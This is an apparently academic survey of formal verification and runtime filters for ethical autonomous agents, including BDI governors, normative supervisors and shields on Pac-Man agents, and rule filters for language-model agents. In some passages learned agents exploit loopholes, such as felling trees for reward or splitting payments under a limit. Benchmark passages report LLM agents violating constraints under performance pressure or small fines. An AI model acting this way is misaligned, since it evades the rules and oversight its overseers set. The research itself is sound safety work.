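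Suppose a programmer rewrites the home-care robot's three plans in Gwendolen. The resident may be in the bathroom or the kitchen, and her daughter may or may not be reachable, which gives four sets of inputs. The programmer wants to prove this property:

□(B(resident_in(bathroom)) → ¬D(go_to(bathroom)))

Here □ means "always", B means that the agent believes something, and D means that it has attempted an action. AJPF returns a counterexample in which the resident is in the bathroom and the robot sets off to join her. If the programmer marks the bathroom as private and adds `not private(Room)` to the plan's guard, the property holds in all four cases. But another desirable property, that the robot eventually gives a reminder whenever medicine is due, now fails, because no plan applies when the resident is in the bathroom and her daughter is unreachable.

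The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual algorithm for checking temporal properties. The model checker builds an automaton that accepts only runs that violate the property, combines it with the model of the system, and searches for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. If there is none, the property holds on every run of the model.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF for Gwendolen agents because it checks the code that will actually run, and does so before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The paper also suggests translating the properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with what they wanted.

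### The proof about Ethan

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF in 2013 to check Ethan, their language for agents that rank plans by the principles they violate. They took the scenario with the head-on intruder and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each evasive plan could succeed or fail. They proved that whenever the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried alternative violates one at least as grave. This took four formulas:

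□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate([φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₂) → B others_violate([φ₂, φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The principles are to follow the turn-right rule (φ₁), stay above 500 feet (φ₂), avoid objects on the ground (φ₃) and avoid other aircraft (φ₄). The belief `concern(φ)` means that the selected plan violates φ, and `others_violate(L)` means that every untried plan violates at least one principle in the list L. When the agent turns left, for example, it violates φ₁. The first formula then holds because the two remaining plans, returning to base and making an emergency landing, both violate φ₄.

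Each formula took between 21 and 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer, and AJPF explored 54 states.

These four formulas are weaker than Ethan's full ranking. Once the left turn has failed, the agent should return to base, which violates only φ₄, rather than make an emergency landing, which violates φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄. An agent that wrongly chose the landing would still satisfy all four formulas, because returning to base violates φ₄ and φ₄ is in every list. Dennis and colleagues noted that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan, and in 2016 they reported this stronger result, again relative to the agent's beliefs.

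The team called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale. AJPF's property language had no terms for ethics, so they had to give the agent extra beliefs and rules solely for the proof. They considered this undesirable because such additions can affect the behaviour of the program being checked.

### Proofs about the Bristol robots

For *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rewrote the 2014 consequence engine in Java and checked it independently of any particular environment. Their test environment had four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the person has a collision, and the robot has a collision. Each action either leads to a given outcome or doesn't, which makes 16 yes-or-no choices and 65,536 combinations.

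The team proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for the other three actions. It selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action either does so too or harms the person.

On the five-by-five grid, the team proved that the robot always reached its target. They also proved a limited safety property: if a person was in danger and the robot had a safe path to them, that person did not fall into the hole. They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and found that the second person fell in 71.9% of the time. This figure does not carry over to the physical robots, because on the grid the robot could reach any square in one step and each person had a 50% chance of moving at each step, whereas the e-pucks drove steadily towards the hole.

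Bremner and colleagues later checked the decision module that ranked tasks by Asimov's laws. The test environment supplied no distances. For each pair of tasks and each law, it stated only that one task was better, that the other was, or that they were equal. The team proved three properties of the chosen task:

- No alternative keeps the person safer.
- If an alternative obeys the person's order better, the chosen task keeps the person safer.
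- If an alternative keeps the robot safer, the chosen task either keeps the person safer or obeys the order better.

Two of the printed formulas do not match these explanations. The formula for the first law appears to reverse the two tasks, and the one for the third law swaps the person's danger with the robot's. Anyone repeating the check should follow the paper's prose instead.

Adding one task made the check much harder:

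| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Not reported | Stopped after a week |
| Three | No circular rankings | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Two tasks can compare in 27 ways under the three laws. Three tasks form three pairs, which can compare in 27³ = 19,683 ways, before counting walking distances and waiting times. Many of these combinations are impossible, such as A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. When circular rankings like this were included, the module sometimes had no best task to choose, so an attempt to prove that it always chose a task failed quickly. After the team excluded these rankings, the proof succeeded in about three days.

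The assumption is reasonable because distances cannot form such a circle. For less certain assumptions, Bremner and colleagues point to a method that generates a monitor from the assumptions. The monitor can react if the running system leaves the conditions the proof covers.

The proof covered three tasks, which the team considered sufficient because the planner adds three. In the "save human" experiment, however, the module compared five, including the controller's original two. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but the team did not prove it. AJPF also checked a Java translation of the module's rules rather than the Python code that ran on the robot. Bremner and colleagues recommended building a model checker for Python.

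*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that no procedure, however much computing power it has, can confirm compliance with a rule as simple as "never open the safe" for every possible program. A procedure can check requirements that cover a fixed number of steps.

### When the proof holds and the outcome is bad

Each of Ethan's formulas has a belief on both sides of the implication, and none refers to an actual aircraft or person. A property can therefore still hold even if the aircraft lands on people camping in a field because the planner missed them or left the collision label off its plan.

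The proofs about the Bristol robots have the same limit. If the simulator predicts the wrong path for a person, the decision module can rank the tasks correctly and still send the robot to the wrong place. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, and they claim only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

The proof is still useful because it would make a mistaken ranking unlikely, so investigators could concentrate on the sensors, the simulator and the planner after an accident. A regulator deciding whether to license the aircraft, however, needs an estimate of how often it will hit someone. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this if engineers supply error rates for the sensors and the planner, but as with the 71.9% from the grid, a figure that is exact for the model can still be wrong for the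 real machine.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Even with perfect information, a governor can correctly follow rules that are themselves wrong. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their work on Juno, a BDI system that reimplements an ethical reasoner called HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) so that AJPF can check it.

A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. A rule called a mechanism determines when each consequence occurs, and a number called a utility represents how good or bad it is. Under HERA's "but-for" test of causation, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

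Different moral theories can use the same kind of model. In this case the theory was the doctrine of double effect, the principle from Catholic theology that Arkin's team used in a stricter version. Juno permits an action only if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. No intended consequence has a negative utility.
3. At least one intended consequence has a positive utility.
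4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

The house can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. Its mechanisms look like common sense:

```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
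```

Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. In a fire at night, the house has four options:

| Option | Are the lights on? | Are people safe? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | No | No | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | Yes | No | −1 |
| Attempt an evacuation | No | No, because they cannot see to leave | 0 |
| Do both | Yes | Yes | 9 |

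Doing both is plainly best, but it fails condition 4. Without the lights, people could not see to leave, so they would not be safe. The lights are therefore a means to safety, and their utility is negative. The other options fail condition 5 because none has a total utility above zero. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing, so the residents stay in a dark, burning house. Raising the value of safety from 10 to 10 million would make no difference, because condition 4 ignores how large the utilities are.

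The printed model is simplified and has some gaps, but the full model is in the team's published software. The printed version lists having the lights on as the intended consequence of turning them on, so that action also fails condition 2. It gives no utility for people leaving the house, which is the intended consequence of an evacuation. If the missing value counts as zero, evacuation fails condition 3 and would be blocked in daylight too. The listing also has no mechanism for `danger_in_house` and uses `daylight` without declaring it. Condition 4 alone blocks the evacuation at night, whatever the missing values are.

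Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, with a utility of −1 for the electricity use and zero for the lights. The cost does not help anyone escape, so it would be a side effect instead of a means, and condition 4 would no longer block the evacuation. The result therefore depends on whether the model assigns the −1 to the lights or to the electricity use, even though the situation is the same.

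This repair does not address the cause of the problem. People invoke double effect to rule out acts like killing one patient to give his organs to five others, and a small electricity bill is not a wrong of that kind. But the model records both as negative numbers, so condition 4 applies to both. A designer could instead restrict the condition to harms to people and leave running costs to condition 5.

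In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) formalised several other versions of the doctrine, of increasing strength, and simulated scenarios that psychologists had used to test whether people follow it. Their method can also be used as a layer to check a planner or a neural network, if the system exposes a few of its parameters.

### Is stakeholder approval enough?

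Dennis and Fisher divide the properties worth proving into two categories. The first concerns whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually shown by proving that it always chooses the least unethical option. This category includes the proofs about Ethan and Asimov's laws. The second concerns whether the rules themselves are right, shown by checking the agent's choices in scenarios where people agree on the answer. The categories roughly match what engineers call verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification describes the system people wanted. Juno's double-effect reasoner applied its five conditions correctly, but the house failed an obvious scenario test because it did not always evacuate in a fire.

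They also ran a scenario test on the low-fuel aircraft, adding an empty field to the three bad landing sites. They checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft landed on the public road only if the empty field was unavailable.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue that such tests are necessary even when a system states its values explicitly. Some researchers disagree, on the grounds that stakeholders can read and approve the values and their order, which makes the system correct by construction. In the smart home, however, each mechanism looked reasonable, and the developers missed the consequence of combining them with condition 4. Dennis and Fisher argue that many other people would have missed it too.

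The example is persuasive only against having people approve rules without seeing what they lead to. No stakeholders took part, so it is not evidence of how often they would miss such a fault, but they would hardly do better than specialists at tracing the effects of five conditions on four mechanisms. However, people can also approve behaviour in specific scenarios, which is itself a form of validation. A resident who was told "in a fire at night, the house will do nothing" would have objected at once.

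Scenario tests are also limited, because somebody has to think of the scenario and people have to agree on the right answer. People agree about what to do in a fire, but not about many of the dilemmas in the literature on machine ethics. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) mentions an "ethical Turing test", which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. This gives testers an answer to check against, but another ethicist might choose differently. Even when people agree on the answer, they may disagree on how to fix the model. For example, the researchers who built Juno all wanted the house evacuated, but could not at first agree on what to change.

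### Changing contexts

Approval can also go out of date, because the right rules may depend on the time of day or on what the residents are doing. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, designed Juno to handle this. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a set of changes that apply to the model when it holds.

In their simplest example, the house switches off a light if doing so has a total utility above zero. Saving electricity is worth 1. In the evening, poor visibility is worth −10, so the total is −9 and the house leaves the light on. At night, when people are asleep, poor visibility is worth 0, so the total is 1 and the house switches the light off.

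The team tried two moral theories in a house with a games console that keeps noisy children quiet. A utilitarian agent chose the action with the highest total utility. A Kantian agent followed the rule that nobody may be used merely as a means, which HERA expresses as:

∀p (means(p) → end(p))

A person *p* is a means if an action achieves its goal through something that affects them, and an end if the goal itself benefits them. The Kantian rule can only veto. On a quiet evening it would allow the house to evacuate as readily as to turn on the lights, so the team used utilities to choose among the permitted actions. The agents behaved as follows:

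| Situation | Utilitarian agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fire | Evacuates | Evacuates |
| Children are noisy while a parent wraps presents | Turns on the console | Turns on the console |
| Children are noisy while a parent watches television | Turns on the console | Leaves the console off |

The children are an end as well as a means because they benefit from the presents. They gain nothing from the parent's television programme, and their enjoyment of the game does not count because it is not the goal.

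With AJPF, the team proved a safety property for both agents, covering every combination and sequence of contexts:

□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

One property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. This covers only the attempt, so sounding an evacuation alarm in a dark house would satisfy the property even if the occupants could not find the door.

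Dennis and colleagues expected users to change such settings themselves. If a parent's new rule broke the fire property, AJPF could return the situation in which the house would fail to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher later proposed that systems which learn their users' values should recheck themselves against standard scenarios and report any preference that conflicts with them. Juno's contexts must not contradict one another where they overlap, and the team left such conflicts for later work. They also acknowledged that developers could use the same technique to encode unethical behaviour, and that someone must decide whose values the model includes.

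### Checking sets of rules

More recent work applies formal checks to a wider range of rules and systems. *Formal Raising* (2026) reviews a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligations with time to verify properties such as fairness and explainability. The paper itself proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development.

Other researchers use SLEEC rules, which specify how a system should respond to particular conditions in line with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) checks such rules for an assistive robot called ALMI. Lawyers, ethicists, regulators and users contribute rules, so subtle conflicts are likely. One method checks pairs of rules for problems, including timing problems, and the tool LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set. *Runtime Enforcement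 for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) enforces SLEEC rules while the system runs.

A set of rules can be consistent and still be useless. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) formalises rules for systems that use people's financial data in mental health care. Its developers checked the rules with Z3, a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of formulas. Z3 found one, so the rules were consistent. But in that situation the system collected and used no data and had no supervisor, so a system could satisfy every rule by doing nothing.

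The developers therefore tested particular scenarios. They described violations, such as using data without valid consent, and used Z3 to confirm that the rules excluded each one. This is fairly weak evidence, since a rule against using data without consent should exclude that violation. They also confirmed that the rules allowed data collection when every ethical requirement was met. This second kind of test would have exposed the fault in the smart home, where the rules permitted no action at all in a fire at night.

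## Rule filters on learned agents

BDI researchers have proved much about what their governors do in each possible situation, but they have seldom run an agent thousands of times when it had a strong reason to break its rules. Reinforcement-learning researchers do this routinely. Their agents learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, which is expressed as a number. Experimenters can compare an agent's score and its number of norm violations with and without a filter.

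The results from these agents show how a filter similar to a BDI governor performs when the agent it filters benefits from breaking the rules. They do not measure how well a BDI governor itself works, because these agents have no plan library and no intentions.

### The normative supervisor

Emery Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori built a filter called the normative supervisor. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced it, and Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested it on a larger scale. It acts every time the agent is about to move:

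1. The agent's software sends the supervisor the current state and the available actions.
2. A translator turns these into facts and adds the norms, written as defeasible rules.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value, which is its learned prediction of total future reward.

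If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It assumes each action in turn to be obligatory, counts the rules that then apply and the rules that this assumption defeats, and gives the action a score:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score. This score counts rules without weighing how grave each violation is.

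The team tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects food pellets in a maze while two ghosts wander at random. Eating a pellet earns 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, and each move loses 1. A ghost that catches Pac-Man normally ends the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

The main norm, which the team called "vegan", forbids Pac-Man to eat ghosts. It puts 800 of the game's 2,170 points out of reach, so it conflicts with the goal. The agent can only move in four directions or stop, and has no action called "eating". The team therefore added constitutive norms, under which moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to end up in the same cell.

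They used two learned agents. The "hungry" agent had learned to hunt scared ghosts. The "safe" agent's training did not distinguish scared ghosts from ordinary ones, so it had learned to avoid them all. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games:

| Norms | Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 90.5% | 1,208 | 67 |
| None | Hungry | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1,740 |
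| Vegan | Safe | 91.4% | 1,217 | 20 |
| Vegan | Hungry | 90.7% | 1,210 | 43 |
| Vegetarian (only blue ghosts forbidden) | Hungry | 89.3% | 1,344 | 790, all orange |
| Vegan, with the power pellets off limits | Hungry | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, with the areas around the power pellets off limits | Hungry | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm reduced the hungry agent's ghost-eating by about 97.5%. The agent lost a quarter of its score but won as many games as before. Under the same norm and filter, it still ate about twice as many ghosts as the safe agent. An agent's learned preferences therefore affect how often it breaks a rule, even when a filter checks every move.

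The 2021 test covered only 100 games with a less experienced agent. The hungry agent ate no ghosts under the vegan norm in that test, so this result alone could have made the filter seem perfect.

An alternative is to train the agent to respect the norm. Noothigattu and colleagues had done this for the same maze, and their agent ate 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games, close to the supervisor's results. The supervisor's main advantage is that engineers can change a norm without retraining the agent. It is also fast on a problem of this size. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions on a laptop, although finding a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

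### Exceptions and loopholes

The team also tested a norm called "all or nothing", under which Pac-Man had to avoid eating ghosts, but once it had eaten one, it could eat any number for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, the hungry agent violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards affected the agent's learning and led it more often into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. This is plausible, but the difference between 43 ghosts eaten under the plain norm and 55 violations under this one is small enough to be chance. The team suggested withholding rewards that an agent earns by violating a norm.

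A clearer example comes from a game about a merchant who collects wood and ore in a forest and sells them at a market. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni gave the merchant a norm against deforestation. At first, only picking up wood counted as deforestation, and the merchant was allowed one piece. The merchant complied but kept felling trees and leaving the wood on the ground, because it had earned a small reward in training for each tree it felled. The team had to add a norm that counted felling as deforestation too.

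In the first version, the supervisor worked correctly, but the agent still felled the forest's trees. A BDI agent might do the same if a programmer gave it a plan for felling trees, but a learned agent needs no such plan because it finds whatever profitable behaviour the norms do not forbid.

### Why checking one step is not enough

Most of the vegan norm's violations happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Pac-Man might eat a ghost by moving either way, or by standing still, since a ghost could walk into him. The team proved that only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man with no compliant action: this one and a dead end with a scared ghost at its mouth.

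Because the supervisor checks only what might happen on the next move, it allowed the agent to enter the corridor and eat the power pellet. Neither action broke a rule, but they led to a position where every action was forbidden several moves later.

One remedy is to forbid the step that leads to a trapped position. After finding these positions in the supervisor's logs, the team added a norm against entering some dangerous parts of the maze when a ghost was near. In the 2021 tests of the vegetarian version, this reduced the number of blue ghosts eaten from one in 100 games to none. But the team had to find the positions first, and such a norm can easily forbid more than it needs to.

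The last two rows of the table show how much this can hurt performance. With the power pellets off limits, no ghost ever became scared, so Pac-Man could not violate the vegan norm. It could still win without eating a power pellet, but it usually lost. When the agent's preferred move was into a forbidden cell and its second choice was to stop, it stayed where it was until the game changed or a ghost caught it. The forbidden cells also gave the ghosts more places to trap it. The stricter version put some of the ordinary food off limits too, which made winning impossible. Pac-Man ate no ghosts under either version, so a test that counted only violations would have ranked both above the useful one.

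Another remedy is to include the norms in training, so that the agent learns to avoid violating them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a 2022 paper, used the supervisor during training on a small Pac-Man game with one ghost. A later approach, normative restraining bolts, attaches a penalty to each violation. According to AIhub, it handles exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations well, but engineers have to find suitable penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changes. A newer version treats each norm as a separate objective.

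### Shields that look ahead

In shielding, the filter stays outside the agent but accounts for what could happen later. A shield is a filter that software generates from a safety requirement, usually written in temporal logic, and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to learned agents and pointed out that a shield does not depend on how the learning algorithm works.

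The early shields aimed to prevent every violation, which is often impossible when other agents move unpredictably. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore worked with probabilities. Before the agent starts, a model checker calculates the risk of each action in each state. This is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after the action, assuming that the agent then behaves as safely as it can. The shield allows an action *a* only if

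δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk of the safest available action

where δ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest actions.

Suppose Pac-Man could turn into a dead end while a scared ghost is nearby. The supervisor would allow the turn, since Pac-Man cannot eat the ghost on its next move. A shield might calculate a 30% risk that Pac-Man eats a ghost if it turns and a 2% risk if it carries on. With δ at 0.5, the limit is 4%, so the shield blocks the turn.

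The limit is relative to the risk of the safest action, so the shield always allows at least one action. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, however much it would help achieve the goal. If the safest action has a 60% risk and δ is 0.5, the limit is 120%, so the shield blocks nothing even though every action is dangerous. Each risk is also calculated as if the agent will act safely afterwards, so an agent that keeps taking small permitted risks can run a larger total risk than any single calculation shows.

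To look ahead, the shield needs a model of where every agent can move and how likely each move by the other agents is. Jansen and colleagues learned these probabilities by watching the other agents in small arenas. They left rewards out of the model, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full one. The shield's guarantees hold only as far as the model is accurate. Little unexpected happens in a maze, but a robot in a nursing home would need comparable statistics about the residents.

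Recent work tries to make the model easier to obtain or its exactness less critical. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces exact probabilities with a set of possible ones and requires the safety limit to hold even under the worst probabilities in that set.

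Other shields do not need a full model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang et al., 2023) describes one used in a Pac-Man game without a model of how the ghosts move. Sensors detected ghosts one or two cells away, and the shield treated every neighbouring cell as a possible next position for a ghost. It looked two steps ahead, which is better than one but not enough to foresee danger in a long corridor.

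*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to options. An option is a course of action lasting several steps, such as driving to the next junction, and is the closest equivalent in these studies to a BDI plan. The safety of an option is the probability that every step in it is safe, so an option with ten steps that are each 99% safe is about 90% safe. A learned component, the safety critic, estimates this probability from experience, and the agent chooses risky options less often.

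Ascari and colleagues tested the method on a simulated town where a driver has to avoid pedestrians and a military zone. On the larger of two maps, a critic trained beforehand kept violations close to zero. A critic that learned alongside the driver reduced violations by 87% compared with the same learner without a shield. The experiments assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, and the designers supplied the options. The method is weaker than a veto because it only makes unsafe options less likely.

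Studies of shielding often report that the filter improves the agent's performance as well as its safety. The performance gain probably does not carry over to ethical norms. In the simulated town, a driver who hits a pedestrian fails the task, so avoiding the collision also serves the goal. By contrast, the vegan norm lowers a successful player's score, and more lookahead cannot recover the lost points.

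### Shields and second-best duties

Shields also have trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. In another version of the merchant game, the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must hand its goods to the bandits rather than fight them. It cannot leave home without crossing a dangerous area.

Neufeld and colleagues translated these norms into temporal formulas that a shield could use. The formula for full compliance forbade the merchant ever to be in danger, so it could not set out. They then dropped the first duty and kept only the second. This let the merchant leave, but its most profitable route went through both dangerous areas, since paying the bandits was enough to comply. The normative supervisor produced the behavior the team wanted: the merchant entered danger only when there was no other way, handed over its goods when it did, and kept to the safe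 route when it had a choice.

The shielding software was unfinished at the time, so the team worked out by hand which routes the formulas allowed instead of running a shield. The comparison is still useful because the fault is in the formulas. A probabilistic shield could also keep the merchant at home if waiting there has no risk.

The supervisor can represent duties that apply after a violation, but it does not plan ahead. The shield does plan ahead, but its rules are usually written in a language that can only classify histories as acceptable or unacceptable.

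### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser, a payment system or a program that runs code. Developers can write a rule into the prompt, in which case the model pursuing the goal also decides whether to follow the rule. Or they can put the rule in a separate program between the model and its tools, as Arkin's team put a governor between a controller and its weapons.

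*AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for rules of the second kind. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and an enforcement step. For example:

```
trigger:  the agent is about to make a payment
check:    the amount is above a set limit
enforce:  ask the user to confirm
```

The rules are similar in form to AgentSpeak plans. The developers built versions for agents that run code, control robots and drive cars. Another enforcement step is to have the model re-examine what it has done. This returns the decision to the model, so it is a weaker safeguard than asking a human to confirm.

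A rule like this one has the same gap as the one-step supervisor. An agent that needs to pay €1,500 under a limit of €1,000 could make two payments of €750. Each would pass unless a further condition covered the running total.

Many rules depend on facts that do not appear in the tool call, such as whether a customer has agreed to share her data. *ShieldAgent* (2025) is a separate agent that tries to establish such facts. For each proposed action, it collects the relevant rules, retrieves similar checks it has completed, and writes a step-by-step plan for finding out whether each condition is true. It can use tools for this and keeps a record of recent events. It has the same role as Arkin's evidential reasoner but is more flexible and less predictable, because a model writes the procedure for gathering evidence. Filters can also be too strict, as with the Pac-Man agent that never won a game.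 The benchmark that accompanies *ShieldAgent* includes safe runs as well as violations, so testers can find out whether a filter blocks actions it should allow.

### Performance targets against rules

Other tests measure how well language models keep to constraints without such a filter. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave agents work tasks with a performance target that conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. In one version of each scenario, the instructions demanded the result outright, while in the other the agent was only under pressure to meet the target.

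Across 12 models, the violation rate ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most violated the constraint in at least a quarter of cases. Some models later classified their own behaviour as unethical. Those models could identify the violation, so a clearer statement of the rule might not have helped. The rates are dated because developers have released many models since, but the wide range suggests that how often a governor must intervene depends heavily on which model it supervises.

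*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the penalty for breaking a regulation and what the model learned about a peer. The model Kimi K2.5 complied at these rates:

| Information about a peer | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 38% | 90% | 96% |
| The peer paid a fine | 92% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| The peer escaped a fine | 75% | 28% | 74% | 91% |
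| The peer complied | 92% | 62% | 92% | 96% |

When the model was told nothing about a peer, adding a small fine reduced its compliance from 94% to 38%. The model probably treated the fine as a low price for breaking the norm, much as an N-2APL agent would if its goal had a higher priority than the sanction. But removing the fine would not make an N-2APL agent comply more often. These figures are for one model, and others may respond differently. In the study, models also complied more with a norm from their community than with one from the media or from industry, and least with a government regulation.

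A governor that blocks the action outright would make the size of the fine irrelevant. A rule in a prompt cannot block the action, and these results suggest that its effect can depend on details unrelated to the rule's importance.

### Language models inside BDI agents

Some researchers have combined language models with BDI agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes several uses for a language model in these agents, including turning ordinary text into beliefs. It also describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI reasoning cycle but lets people write the agent's instructions in natural language.

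*Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) presents a simulated child that trainee helpline counsellors can talk to. Hand-written BDI rules control the course of the conversation, and a language model makes it sound more natural. The developers advise against replacing the BDI part with the language model, partly because of the model's biases. However, the rules serve the aims of the training course and do not check the child's replies against ethical norms.

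A designer could add an ethical governor to a system like this, but would have to decide where to put it. If the governor approved the BDI agent's choice of reply before the language model wrote it out, the model could add a sentence that the governor had not checked.
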